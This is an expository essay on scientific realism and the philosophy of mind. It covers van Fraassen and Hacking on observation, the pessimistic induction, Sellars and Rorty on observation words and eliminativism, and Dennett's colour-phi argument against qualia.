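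But it is still not clear why human eyesight should matter so much. Maxwell imagined a mutant who sees X-rays, and the philosopher Paul Churchland imagined humanoids with electron microscopes built into their left eyes, who could observe viruses. Van Fraassen accepts that our beliefs about the world would change if we came to count such creatures as members of our community. Foss (1984) and other critics have objected to making belief depend on human powers. *Constructive Empiricism* uses the example of migratory birds, which can sense the earth's magnetic field. People have mapped the field in detail with compasses and other instruments, probably better than any bird could. Yet on van Fraassen's view, acquiring the birds' sense would entitle us to believe in the field, while the maps do not. This is hard to accept if the line between observable and unobservable things is meant to separate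 safer beliefs from riskier ones.

Hacking used microscopes to argue that people can have good evidence for things too small to see. An electron microscope shows small dark spots, called dense bodies, in red blood platelets. To check whether the microscope creates the spots, biologists can look at the same platelets with a fluorescence microscope, which works by an unrelated physical process, and they see the same arrangement. To be sure they are comparing the same cell, they put the platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. The grid's makers draw it at a visible size, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result, and every kind of microscope shows the letters they drew. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if such different instruments kept producing the same false picture.

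Van Fraassen replied that Hacking assumes the makers succeeded in producing a tiny grid with those letters on it, which is part of what the microscopes were supposed to show. He also denies that every persistent agreement must have a true explanation. An agnostic could add that biologists discard results as artefacts when their instruments disagree, so some of the agreement comes from selection.

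In 2001 van Fraassen also compared microscope images to rainbows, which he called "public hallucinations". Everyone can see a rainbow, and a camera can photograph it, but there is no coloured arch in the sky, and two people standing apart see it in different places. The 42-degree angle formed by the sun, the cloud and the observer stays constant. Other public hallucinations do show real things. If we see a tree reflected in a lake, we can look at the tree itself and work out how the reflection relates to it. We cannot look at a virus directly, so we have to assume that the microscope image relates to the virus in a similar way.

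This comparison explains how an agnostic can take microscope images seriously, but it does little to weaken Hacking's argument. Biologists can test a microscope on a hair or a scratch that they can also see without it, and then move to smaller things. Van Fraassen is right that this is extrapolation, but so is predicting the next eclipse, and the agreement between unrelated instruments is evidence that the extrapolation to smaller things is sound. He says he doesn't much mind if people reject his view of optical microscopes, as long as they accept it for electron microscopes.

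### Successful theories that were wrong

Realists often argue that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan answered with a list of once-successful theories about things that scientists now think do not exist, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medieval medicine, phlogiston, caloric and the ether. He guessed that there were half a dozen such theories for every successful one whose central entities we still believe in. The "pessimistic induction" is the argument that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false, since so many past ones did.

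Some of these examples are weak. Doctors who believed in humours could not predict much, and realists usually count a theory as successful only if it correctly predicts something it was not designed to fit. The ether is a much better example. Early in the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel explained light as waves, which he believed travelled through an unseen medium that fills space. Poisson worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. Poisson thought this was absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

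Fresnel also worked out how much light a surface reflects. For light that hits a piece of glass head-on, the fraction is

R = ((n − 1) / (n + 1))²

where n, the refractive index, is about 1.5 for ordinary glass. This gives (0.5 / 2.5)² = 0.04, so each surface of a windowpane reflects about 4 per cent of the light. Physicists still use the formula, but they derive it from James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields, and they no longer believe that the fields need a mechanical medium.

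Realists reply that the parts of Fresnel's theory that produced his success have survived. The derivation requires something that oscillates and meets certain conditions at the surface of the glass, and an electric field can do this as well as an ether. Saatsi (2005) studied the change from Fresnel's theory to Maxwell's and defended realism about the properties that produced the success, which very different things could share. Stein goes further and asks why we should say the ether did not exist. Nothing has all the properties that nineteenth-century physicists gave it, but the same is true of their atoms. And ordinary bodies do exchange momentum with something that fills the space between them, which we now call the electromagnetic field.

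This reply is easy to make in hindsight. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that realists identify the parts of a theory responsible for its success by looking at which parts survived, so it is not surprising that the two match. Clerk Maxwell thought the medium was essential. Stein quotes him arguing that when energy travels between bodies, "there must be a medium or substance" that holds it on the way. But he removed his detailed mechanical models from the finished theory because he knew they were guesswork. So scientists can sometimes tell in advance which parts of a theory are weakly supported, though even Clerk Maxwell was wrong about how much of the ether he could keep.

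His mistake is also an example of what Stanford, in a 2006 book, called the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the correct theory. Stanford's main examples come from the study of heredity. Darwin thought that the parts of the body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same line of hereditary material. Such alternatives are more serious rivals than Newton's moving sun, which a philosopher can easily invent, because later scientists accepted these theories, which also fitted the earlier evidence.

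Psillos replies that scientists can learn from this history. If they look for more varied evidence and test more alternatives, their theories should change less deeply over time. This prediction is plausible, but nobody can count the alternatives that scientists have yet to imagine.

Realists can also lower their risk of being wrong by believing less. Chakravartty (2021), in *Realist Representations of Particles*, calls this walking a tightrope. Someone who believes only that "electron" refers to something is fairly safe from future discoveries but has hardly any view about electrons, and physicists may later reject any detail that person adds. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether particles are objects or only states of fields. Van Fraassen notes that even the number of particles can depend on the observer's frame of reference, which makes them rather like rainbows. Dieks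 (2025), in *Science and scientific realism*, also uses quantum physics to challenge the idea that knowledge of atoms has grown by steady refinement. A realist who believes only the equations has to answer Newman's objection that some set of things will nearly always fit a bare structure.

The history is therefore a good reason not to believe everything in a successful theory, but a weaker reason to doubt that the theory is about something real and unobserved, since Fresnel was right that something in a beam of light oscillates.

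### Whether the two sides still disagree

Stein thinks that once realists and instrumentalists have learned these lessons, no real difference remains between them. Great physicists have made mistakes by holding either view too simply. Henri Poincaré regarded the ether as a fiction, so he would not take seriously the idea that charged particles exchange momentum with it. Christiaan Huygens made the opposite mistake when he rejected Newton's universal gravitation because he saw no mechanism that could produce it. He proposed instead that a fine, swirling matter pushes things towards the earth. James Clerk Maxwell did better than either. He believed in a medium, but he also wrote that the value of asking how bodies act on one another at a distance lay in the research it stimulated.

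A refined instrumentalist, in Stein's sense, thinks of theories as tools for more than predicting laboratory results. Physicists also use quantum theory to calculate the density of aluminium, and they use old theories to find clues to better ones. Some realists say that only they can explain why certain methods of research succeed. Stein replies that an instrumentalist can adopt a method simply because it works. So Stein still sees nothing more for a realist to want from a theory that represents the phenomena correctly.

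Psillos thinks that whether Stein's instrumentalist still disagrees with the realist depends on what "representing the phenomena" means. If it includes identifying the unseen causes of what we observe, the instrumentalist has become a realist. If those causes are only fictions, then theories are only instruments, and the two sides still disagree. He takes the dispute to be about whether unobserved things connect the events we observe. Realists can say that an inference from one observation to another is reliable because the theory linking them is true. Instrumentalists can use the same inference, but Psillos thinks they leave its reliability unexplained and treat atoms as less real than tables.

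Stein is probably right that a working physicist can get by with either view. But this shows that the two views are the same only if we assume that a difference nobody can detect is no difference. Physicists eventually accepted this about Newton's absolute speeds. It is much harder to believe about electrons, and anyone who generalises from absolute speed is close to verificationism again.

Psillos agrees that the gap between realism and one version of instrumentalism has nearly closed. By 2015 Stanford was willing to say that atoms probably exist. He now disagrees with realists mainly about the future, since he expects scientists to replace their central ideas as thoroughly as they have in the past. Psillos calls this position wait-and-see instrumentalism and considers it "more or less identical with an extra cautious realism". He doubts that historians can settle the remaining dispute,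 because the historical record contains plenty of both continuity and upheaval.

In 1984 Arthur Fine proposed dropping the question of whether theoretical entities really exist. His "natural ontological attitude" is to accept the well-established results of science in the same way we accept that there are chairs in the room. Realists add that electrons *really* exist, and their opponents add that "true" means something like "useful". Fine adds neither claim and leaves scientists to decide how confident to be about each entity. Alan Musgrave, a realist, objected that anyone who thinks electrons exist in the same sense as chairs is already a realist. Van Fraassen, an anti-realist, objects that people can rely on a theory without believing it, and that Fine has given no reason to ignore the difference.

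Fine's advice is easiest to follow when scientists agree. Around 1900, chemists and physicists were still arguing about whether atoms were real or only a convenient way of keeping track of how substances combine. They had no established result to accept, and they were asking the very question that Fine wants to drop. He could reply that they answered it within about ten years, mostly by experiment and without a general theory of what "real" means.

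## Sellars and Rorty on observation words and existence

Van Fraassen drew the line between what we observe and what we infer at the limits of human eyesight. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought the line depends on what people have learned to report. Richard Rorty agreed, and in 1965 he asked whether people might one day stop reporting pains, as they had stopped reporting demons. Sellars and Rorty shared most of their views about language, but Sellars was a firm realist about electrons, while Rorty came to deny that any way of describing the world is closer to reality than another.

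### What an observation report requires

Locke, Berkeley and Hume disagreed about how people form general ideas such as colour, but Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that all three assumed that anyone who has a sensation of red is aware of it as red. On this assumption, a child learns the word "red" by attaching a label to a sort of thing she has already noticed. Sellars called this a form of the "myth of the given". He replaced it with psychological nominalism, the view that "all awareness of sorts, resemblances, facts, etc." is a matter of language.

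He granted that babies have sensations, and that sensations of red help cause us to say "red", but denied that having a sensation is enough to know what sort of thing it is. He thought we find this hard to accept because we picture a child learning to talk as someone like ourselves in a strange forest on a dark night, who can already dimly make out the trees.

The name comes from the older kind of nominalism, which denies that universals exist. O'Shea (2017), in *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, points out that Sellars also stated the thesis as the claim that scientists can explain human thought without supposing that minds are related to abstract entities such as redness. Neither version gives a reason to doubt that electrons exist.

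The thesis sounds too strong for animals, since a dog seems to recognise its owner without having a word for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes how he later softened it. He accepted that animals have representations, rather like maps, and can get from "smoke here" to "fire nearby". He still held that they cannot represent the general rule that where there is smoke there is fire. This is a real concession, but his account of observation needs only the narrower claim that nobody can make a *report* without having learned some concepts.

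Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* divides Sellars's account into two parts. The first is a reliable response to a stimulus. A parrot can learn to say "That's red" when it sees something red, and even iron responds reliably to damp air by rusting. The second is a grasp of what the response implies. The parrot does not know that red things are coloured, that scarlet things are red or that nothing is red and green all over, so it is only making a noise. Similarly, if a two-year-old says "The house is on fire", we assume that he is repeating something he heard, but if a five-year-old says it, we ask how she knows and what we should do.

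Sellars also required that a reporter know that her reports are reliable signs of what she reports. So nobody can know by observation that a thing is green without knowing some general facts, such as that people who call things green in daylight are usually right. This looks circular, because people have to learn general facts from observations. Sellars answered that a child can say "green" at the right moments for years before her reports count as knowledge. Once she has learned enough, she can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence, even though she did not know at the time what she now knows about them.

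The logical positivists hoped that observation statements could support the rest of science without needing any support themselves. If Sellars is right, observation statements and the rest of science support each other. He argued that a positivist could not avoid this by falling back on statements about how things *look*, even though these seem impossible to get wrong. In his example, a tie seller named John installs electric lights in his shop and finds that he often calls a tie green and then sees in daylight that it is blue. He learns to say "it looks green" instead. On Brandom's reading, this expresses John's inclination to call the tie green without claiming that it is. John cannot be wrong because he has made no claim about the tie's color, but he had to learn to call things green before he could learn to withhold that claim.

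### Learning to see particles

This account does not restrict observation to things of a certain size. A cloud chamber is a box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. A physics student looks at a hooked trail and works out that a mu-meson, now usually called a muon, made it. After enough practice, she looks into the chamber and simply says "there's a mu-meson". If someone challenges her, she can cite the shape of the trail as evidence, but Brandom argues that being able to give this argument does not mean she used it.

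Her response depends on a chain of events that includes the particle, the trail and the image on her retina. Brandom thinks it is a report of the particle because of what she is prepared to infer from it. For example, she will infer that the thing she has reported is much smaller than a finger, which is not true of the trail. Mu-mesons do not change when she goes from inferring their presence to reporting it. Brandom therefore calls the difference between theoretical and observable things "methodological, rather than ontological", meaning that it concerns how we know about them and not what kind of thing they are.

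Van Fraassen would say that the physicist observes only the trail, because no one could see a mu-meson with unaided eyes. He and Sellars could agree about everything the physicist does and still use "observe" differently. But Sellars's use of the word allows people to have observation terms for things that don't exist. Someone who grew up with the caloric theory might pick up a hot cup and say at once that caloric was flowing into their hand. They would say this reliably, and many of their further inferences would be correct, so "caloric" would be an observation term for them. Even if physicists can learn to report mu-mesons directly, then, we still need another reason to think that mu-mesons exist.

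For Sellars that reason was explanation. The instrumentalists of the 1950s thought of a theory as a device for summarising generalisations about observable things, which scientists could in principle discard once they had the generalisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his reply with the behaviour of gases. For one mole of gas, the simplest law is

PV = RT

where P is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature and R is a constant. Johannes van der Waals, who was thinking about molecules, changed it to

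(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

where b allows for the space that the molecules take up and a for the attraction between them. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two equations agree to within half a per cent. In a tenth of a litre, the simple law gives a pressure of about 246 atmospheres, while van der Waals's gives about 70, which is much nearer the truth. The theory of molecules explains why the simple law works when the gas is thin and why it fails when the molecules are close together. On Sellars's view it is the simple generalisation that scientists could discard, and a good reason to accept the theory is a good reason to believe in molecules.

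An agnostic can also use the second equation, treating a and b as numbers that happen to fit. Sellars's argument works only if a good explanation is evidence of truth, which van Fraassen denies. Still, it shows that someone can give up any fixed boundary around the observable and become more of a realist as a result. Sellars wrote that "science is the measure of all things," though he limited this claim to describing and explaining. He even thought that the solid, coloured table of common sense is only the way a system of particles appears to us, which nearly reverses the instrumentalist view that the table is real and the particles are a tool.

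Sellars applied the same ideas to the mind. He imagined a community whose members can talk about physical things and about one another's speech, but have no concept of thoughts or sensations. Someone then proposes that people who act sensibly in silence have something like speech going on inside them, and that people who seem to see what is not there have inner states like the ones that real things cause. In this story, thoughts and sensations start out as theoretical entities. Later, people learn to report their own thoughts and sensations without inference, as the physicist learned to report mu-mesons.

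If everyday psychology resembles a theory, scientists might replace it with a better one, as Paul Churchland later argued. According to the Encyclopedia, this did not worry Sellars, because people also use words like "intend" to make commitments and hold one another to them, and no description of the brain would serve that purpose.

### Demons and tables

In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, Rorty (1965) defended the identity theory, which he took to be the claim that scientists could conceivably discover that sensations are brain processes. Critics had objected that identical things must share all their properties, and that it makes no sense to call a brain process nagging, as a pain can be. Another materialist, J. J. C. Smart, answered by translating reports of sensations into neutral language. "I see an orange after-image" becomes, roughly, "something is going on in me like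 what goes on when I really see an orange", which leaves open whether what is going on is physical.

Rorty expected endless arguments about whether such translations are accurate. He proposed a "disappearance form" of the theory instead, in which "sensations are brain processes" is short for "what people now call 'sensations' are brain processes". In the same way, what people used to call demonic possession is a kind of psychosis, and nobody expects a psychosis to have the properties of a demon.

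For the comparison, Rorty described a tribe that blames every illness on a demon. After eating sacred mushrooms, the witch-doctors can see the demons near their patients. A blue one with a long nose accompanies epileptics, and a fat red one accompanies people with pneumonia. The witch-doctors know that the fat red demon dislikes a certain mould, so they give it to the patient.

We would tell the tribe that germs and viruses cause disease and that the witch-doctors are hallucinating. But a clever witch-doctor could reply that none of the tribe's predictions has failed. He could say we have shown only that demons always accompany germs and that the mushrooms sometimes make people see things that aren't there. We could even add demons to modern medicine by saying that a disease needs both a germ and a demon. Doctors would predict and cure just as well, but they would also have to explain why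 only witch-doctors can see demons and why germs cannot cause disease alone.

Rorty thought that avoiding these puzzles is an excellent reason to say that there are no demons. If the witch-doctor complains that this is cheating, we can only point out how well it has worked in the past to prefer simpler accounts. Future scientists might have an equally good reason to say that there are no sensations. They could tell us that we had been reporting brain processes all along, and ask us to say "my C-fibres are firing" in place of "I'm in pain". (C-fibres are nerve fibres that philosophers of the time used as a stand-in for whatever happens in the body during pain.)

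The obvious difficulty is that physicists can describe a table as a cloud of molecules, and no one concludes that there are no tables. In principle we could drop "table" and still describe and predict everything, as we said of "demon". Rorty's explanation was that dropping "table" would be "monstrously inconvenient", while dropping "demon" is easy.

### How a word loses its object

He supported this with a general account of how people come to deny the existence of something they used to report. For a thing X and the thing Y that replaces it in explanations, there are six stages:

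1. People report Xs, sometimes by inference and sometimes directly.
2. Scientists discover that laws about Ys explain the laws about Xs, and they find new laws about Xs by studying Ys.
3. People stop inferring that there are Xs.
4. People reinterpret the direct reports of Xs, either (4a) as reports of Ys or (4b) as reports of something mental, such as a hallucination.
5. People stop making the direct reports.
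6. People conclude that there are no Xs.

People can get from stage 2 to stage 6 only if two conditions hold. Condition (A) is that the laws about Ys explain things so much better that changing our habits of speech is less trouble than translating talk of Xs into talk of Ys whenever we want a good explanation. Condition (B) is that we can answer the question "What was I reporting when I reported an X?", either with a Y, as in 4a, or with something mental, as in 4b.

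| | Condition (A): is it worth changing how we speak? | Condition (B): what were people reporting? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demons | Yes | Hallucinations | There are no demons |
| Caloric | Yes | Hardly arises, since people mostly inferred it | There is no caloric |
| Temperature | No, because explanations that use it work well | Not needed | Stops at stage 2 |
| Tables | No | Not needed | Stops at stage 2 |
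| Sensations | No | Brain processes, if Rorty is right | Stops at stage 2 |

The comparison between caloric and temperature shows how much weight Rorty put on direct reports. Physicists explain both by the motion of molecules. But people could feel that something was hot long before they had thermometers, so they say that temperature *is* molecular motion. Few people ever thought they felt caloric itself, and people gave it up without regret. Rorty also imagined that most of us had always seen pink rats that nobody could touch or catch. We would probably resist saying outright that there are no pink rats, and for a long time would say that they are "nothing but" something else.

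The last row of the table is surprising in a paper about the disappearance of sensations. Rorty admitted that only "a fanatical materialist" would bother to give up the word "pain", and that anyone who predicts it will drop out of the language is "almost certainly wrong". He claimed only that we *could* drop it, though the reform would be inconvenient. He also left thoughts out of the theory, because thoughts are about things and he believed this raised separate problems. So the paper does not directly support eliminating beliefs.

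Condition (B) is harder to meet for sensations than for demons. We cannot say that people who reported pains were really reporting something mental, because pains are already mental, so the only candidates left are brain processes. Rorty argued that if our parents taught us to say "I'm in pain" when our C-fibres were active, then we have been reporting C-fibres all our lives without knowing it. He needed psychological nominalism here, because if children had to notice their pains as pains before they could learn the word, the word would already name what they had noticed. He assumed that earlier philosophers had refuted the idea that children need to notice pains as pains first.

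Bayne, in *Rorty on Identity, Privacy, and the Categories*, objects that the argument is circular, because our parents trained us to respond to C-fibres only if pain is the firing of C-fibres. Rorty could say that he needed only to show that this is possible. A deeper problem comes from Sellars, for whom a report requires inference as well as a reliable response. The physicist reports the particle, rather than the trail or the image on her retina, because of what she infers. Someone who has never heard of C-fibres infers nothing about nerves from "I'm in pain", so by that standard they are reporting a pain, whatever is happening in their nerves. Once they learn some physiology they could start to report C-fibres, but it would not follow that they had been doing so since childhood.

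Others objected that people can be wrong about their nerves but not about whether they are in pain. Rorty imagined a future in which a brain scanner's readings have matched everyone's reports for years. Then a man burns himself, winces and sincerely says he feels no pain, although the scanner shows the usual process. Either he has misjudged his own sensation or he does not understand the word "pain", and Rorty could think of no test to tell which. He concluded that other people could overrule the man by saying he had misused the word. Bayne replies that if a scanner reading has become the standard for using "pain", the word's meaning has changed, so the reading no longer contradicts what the man said.

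### Does convenience decide what exists?

Convenience in Rorty's argument covers both the simplicity of an explanation and the ease of keeping our current way of speaking. Doctors who leave out demons can explain disease more simply. Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, point out that scientists ordinarily use this kind of simplicity to choose between empirical theories, so the tribe was wrong about the facts. The trouble of learning to speak differently, however, depends on our habits and not on what is in the patient's body. Under condition (A), we weigh the two against each other by asking whether the gain in explanation is worth the trouble.

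Suppose that the tribe had based its laws, calendar and marriages on demons, so that dropping the word would cause chaos. Its members would then have a good reason to keep saying "demon", but no more reason than before to think that a fat red creature visits people who have pneumonia. Many people would also find it inconvenient to give up astrology, with which Dennett later compared everyday psychology. Conversely, there are fortnights in America even though Americans rarely use the word.

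Much of what Rorty wrote describes when people become willing to say "there are no Xs", and the description is quite plausible. But he also claimed that convenience is the only relevant difference between tables and demons. He acknowledged that a conclusive argument would have to examine the other differences, and he did not attempt one.

Rorty's own paper suggests a better explanation of why we keep tables and reject demons, one that doesn't depend on how hard it is to change our vocabulary. He noticed that nothing can fill the gap in "what people called 'demons' are nothing but …", because germs cause the diseases and hallucinations account for what the witch-doctors see. With a table, the same molecules hold up the plates and reflect the light by which we see it, and most of what we believe about the table is true of them. The bacteria that cause pneumonia may well "dislike" certain moulds,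 but they are not fat, red or shaped like a person.

Caloric is less clear-cut. Moving molecules warm the hand and pass energy from hot bodies to cold ones, as chemists thought caloric did. But those chemists also thought nobody could create caloric, and people can keep producing heat for as long as they rub two things together. Whether this difference is enough to say that caloric does not exist may be partly a decision about words, but the decision depends on facts about heat.

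Rorty thought the difference between demons and sensations was unimportant, because in both cases we would stop asking how the old entities relate to the rest of the world and ask about the new ones instead. His reason is true, but it establishes only which questions we would ask.

### Eliminated or identified?

A reductive materialist says that sensations exist and are brain processes. A strong eliminativist says that there are no sensations, just as there are no unicorns. Rorty seems to have wanted a position in between, in which the word "sensation" picks out brain processes but there are no sensations. Lycan and Pappas argue that no such position exists.

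Reductive materialism holds that the English word "sensation" picks out brain processes, and since there are brain processes, "There are sensations" is true. Strong eliminativism holds that being non-physical is part of what "sensation" means, so if materialism is true, there are no sensations, and people who believe they have them are mistaken. Rorty denied that people who report sensations must have any belief that evidence could refute.

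Lycan and Pappas consider how he might avoid the problem. Perhaps someone who says "I'm in pain" believes only that something hurts, and has no opinion about whether it is a brain process or a state of the soul, just as a person can believe in tables without having a theory of matter. The belief would then be true, but only because there is something that hurts. If that something is a brain process, the position is almost exactly Smart's.

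Rorty's treatment of tables raises the same problem. He said that tables survive because dropping the word would be so inconvenient, and that dropping "sensation" would be "in the highest degree impractical". By that test, sensations should survive too. Tartaglia, in *Did Rorty's Pragmatism Have Foundations?*, notes that even the name "Disappearance Form of the Identity Theory" leaves it unclear whether sensations will disappear or remain as brain processes.

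Rorty answered that "there are no demons" and "sensations are nothing but brain processes" both mean that we could stop using a word to refer to something and still describe and predict as well as before. If so, there is no choice to make between eliminating sensations and identifying them with brain processes. This is close to Carnap's treatment of the two geographers, who agree about everything they could check. But a reductive materialist can accept that we could do without the word "sensation" and still insist that there are sensations. So whether we could do without a word is a different question from whether it refers to anything.

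### No vocabulary closer to reality

Rorty soon gave up the theory. By *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he thought it was a mistake to take any position on how the mind relates to the body. He had come to believe that "there is no one Way the World Is" (quoted in Tartaglia). We can compare one description of the world with another, but we cannot step outside language to compare a description with the world itself. So he thought physics is no closer to reality than everyday talk of tables or pains, and that we should judge each vocabulary by how well it serves some purpose. He compared language to an anteater's snout, which suits the animal's surroundings without representing them.

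Rorty regarded all vocabularies as tools, including the one in which we talk about tables, so on his view electrons are no less real than chairs. The usual instrumentalist believes in tables and regards electrons as useful fictions. Rorty's position removes that contrast, on which most of the argument about theoretical entities has depended. He did not mean that people create the world by talking about it. When Galileo looked through his telescope, light struck his eye however he described it.

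The later view also gives him a reply to the charge that he confused reasons for keeping a word with what makes a sentence true. He could say that, beyond our reasons for using the word "table", there is no fact about whether it is the world's own word for anything. That may be right, but it does not show that there is no fact, beyond those reasons, about whether there is a table in the next room. Carnap kept these two questions apart. Once we have adopted the word, whether there is a table in the room depends on what is in the room, not on what it would be useful to say.

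Rorty thought that the turn many twentieth-century philosophers made to the study of language had allowed Sellars to arrive at psychological nominalism. He took it to be "a turn away from the very idea of answerability to the world". As O'Shea shows, Sellars drew no such conclusion. He wanted psychological nominalism to be part of a scientific account of how minds work. He also thought that some of our statements form a kind of map of our surroundings, which scientists can make more accurate. One can consistently hold that people need language to sort things into kinds and that some ways of sorting fit the world better than others.

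Hilary Putnam objected that Rorty was claiming, from a God's-eye view, that there is no God's-eye view. "No vocabulary is closer to reality than another" sounds like a claim about how vocabularies relate to reality. Tartaglia finds a similar difficulty in Rorty's remarks about Galileo. If the pressure of the light stays the same under every description, that seems to be one way the world is. Tartaglia suggests that Rorty could have meant only that people in the West have always *treated* causes as the part that stays the same, and will probably continue to.

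Rorty replied to Putnam that he was making a suggestion about "cultural politics", not describing reality. He hoped that people who stop thinking their beliefs represent the objective truth will have fewer excuses for fanaticism and intolerance. Tartaglia accepts that this makes Rorty's view consistent, but argues that it removes nearly all the force of his arguments, because he can then say only that we would be better off without his opponents' way of talking, not that they are wrong about knowledge or language. Even that claim depends on whether people who gave up this way of talking would become more tolerant, and the usefulness of believing that they would doesn't settle whether it is true.

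## Verificationism about experience: is there more to how things seem than what can be reported?

People can be wrong about whether there is a table in the next room, but if a white wall under a red lamp looks pink to someone, it is hard to see how they could be wrong that it *looks* pink. The wall would presumably look pink to them whatever words people found useful. Experience is therefore the hardest case for Rorty, and for anyone else who thinks that what exists depends on which ways of talking are useful.

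Sellars's tie seller suggests one answer. If "it looks green" only expresses an inclination to call the tie green, we can explain how things look by explaining what people are inclined to judge and say. Many philosophers object that this leaves out the greenness or pinkness that the person experiences. They call such felt qualities *qualia*. Dennett denied that qualia exist, and one of his best-known arguments starts from an illusion involving two coloured spots.

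### The spot that changes colour

If two small spots a short distance apart light up one after the other, people see a single spot moving. Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours, and Kolers and Michael von Grünau published the answer in 1976. They flashed a red spot and then a green one. People reported that a red spot began to move and abruptly turned green about halfway across, and they used a pointer to show where it changed. Psychologists call this illusion colour phi.

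The green flash began 200 milliseconds after the red one. If a real spot had moved steadily and changed colour halfway, it would have turned green after about 100 milliseconds, before there was any green light to see. The brain must therefore have added the colour change after the green light reached the eye. Did it do so before or after the person consciously experienced the spots?

Dennett discussed this experiment in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and, a year later, in a paper with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne. Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two explanations, both named after ways of falsifying history. The "Orwellian" explanation, after the ministry in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that rewrites old records, is that the person experiences a still red spot and then a still green one, and a false memory of one moving spot immediately replaces both. The "Stalinesque" explanation, after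 Stalin's show trials, is that the person experiences nothing until the brain has processed both flashes and added the movement, much as broadcasters delay a live programme by a few seconds to cut out swearing. The person then experiences the illusion and remembers it accurately.

One way to try to decide between the two explanations is to ask people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people would press it equally fast whether or not a green spot followed. Deliberate responses take little longer than the nerves and muscles require, which leaves no room for a delay of 200 milliseconds. This seems to show that people are conscious of the stationary red spot and then forget it. But a defender of the Stalinesque explanation can reply that people press the button *before* they are conscious of the spot. People often respond to things unconsciously,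 and the instruction to press could have prepared the response.

Asking the subjects cannot settle the question, because on either account they will sincerely report a moving spot. A perfect record of the brain would not settle it either, because both sides can agree about exactly when and where the false information arises and still disagree about whether that was before or after the experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the difference between the two accounts is "a difference that makes no difference", and that there is no fact about which is right.

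### Why there might be no fact

That conclusion does not follow from the lack of a test alone. Even if detectives lose all the evidence about a crime, somebody still committed it. Dennett therefore needs a reason to think colour phi is different, and his main one comes from how the brain works.

Descartes believed that everything we perceive comes together in the pineal gland, near the centre of the brain. If such a place existed, information would become conscious when it arrived there. There would be a fact about whether the brain added the movement before or after that moment, even if nobody could discover it. Dennett calls this imaginary place the Cartesian Theater. Hardly anyone still believes in it, but he thinks many scientists and philosophers reason as if it existed. In fact, different parts of the brain detect colour, shape and movement at different times, and the results affect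 speech, memory and action by different routes.

Dennett and Kinsbourne compare this to an author who emails many drafts of a paper to colleagues. If most of the people who matter read and respond to an early draft, it becomes arbitrary which draft counts as the published one, and therefore whether a particular correction came before or after publication.

They also argue that the brain does not need to produce anything like a film of the moving spot. In January 1815, British soldiers died at the battle of New Orleans, fifteen days after diplomats in Belgium signed a truce. A commander in Calcutta might have heard about the battle first and the truce later, but he could have worked out the true order from the dates on the letters, without acting out the events in sequence. Similarly, the brain can arrive at the judgment that a red spot moved and turned green without producing a series of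 images for anyone to watch.

This is a much better argument than the claim that whatever we cannot test is not a fact. On this view, the distinction between experience and memory fails only over a fraction of a second, so most questions about past experience still have answers. If a surgeon could give you a false memory on Monday of seeing a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, it would be clear that you did not see her on Sunday. And if experimenters lengthen the time between the two flashes, people report two still spots and a later sense that the first one "must have" moved.

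In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) also said that his case against the Cartesian Theater was partly empirical. The philosopher Georges Rey had suggested that some of the brain's stores of information might be the conscious ones. Dennett granted that if anyone found a good reason to sort them this way, scientists could discover facts where he had said there were none. He doubted that anyone would, because the tasks we associate with consciousness are spread over many parts of the brain.

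Even if Dennett is right about colour phi, he has not yet shown that there is nothing more to experience than judgment. In *Living on the Edge* (1993), Dennett points out that there was no first mammal, because mammals evolved gradually from animals that were not mammals, yet mammals exist. Similarly, an experience might have no exact starting time and still be something more than the person's judgment about it.

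### What sort of verificationist?

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett wrote that he was "ready to come out of the closet as some sort of verificationist". In *Get Real* he stated his rule, which he called first-person operationalism: "if the subject can't report it, it isn't part of the ..." For him, an experience that leaves no trace in what a person says, remembers or does is rather like Schlick's idle nucleus inside the electron.

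Unlike Schlick, Dennett applied the verificationist test only to consciousness. He thought the distinction between how things are and how they are *for someone* breaks down only when we are asking about the observer. Other facts can exist even if we can never discover them. Jack Ruby shot Lee Harvey Oswald two days after President Kennedy's assassination, and Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, insists that there is a fact about whether the two men were working together, "even if it forever eludes investigation".

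This exception makes some sense. If Ruby and Oswald conspired, they met or exchanged messages, whether or not anyone now knows it. An experience, by contrast, is supposed to be how things seem to a person. It is odd to say that the red spot seemed motionless to someone for a tenth of a second if that person never had any inkling of it.

### The sun's motion and the Cartesian Theater

Rorty (1998), in *Daniel Dennett on Intrinsicality*, asks when we have to explain a thing and when it is enough to explain why people believe in it. Copernicus's followers explained only why people *thought* the sun went round the earth. Their Aristotelian critics suspected them of confusing a useful device for prediction with a real causal explanation. Seventeenth-century critics of witch-hunting similarly explained why people believed in witches, without having to include witches in their account of the world.

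Rorty thinks Dennett is entitled to do the same with qualia. We talk as if there were something pink on display inside us because we have inherited a set of metaphors, including the Cartesian Theater. Once we have explained why people say and believe that things *really* seem pink, we do not also have to explain real seeming. When critics complain that Dennett has explained consciousness away, Rorty answers that explaining things away is often a good idea, and that science would have made no progress if nobody had allowed it.

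The comparison with the sun also suggests a test for when this is legitimate. The earth's rotation explains sunrise, moving shadows and everything else that people had explained by the sun's motion, including their belief in it, so astronomers no longer needed the sun's daily motion to explain anything. By this test, we may drop qualia if they explain nothing except our belief in them and we can explain that belief without them.

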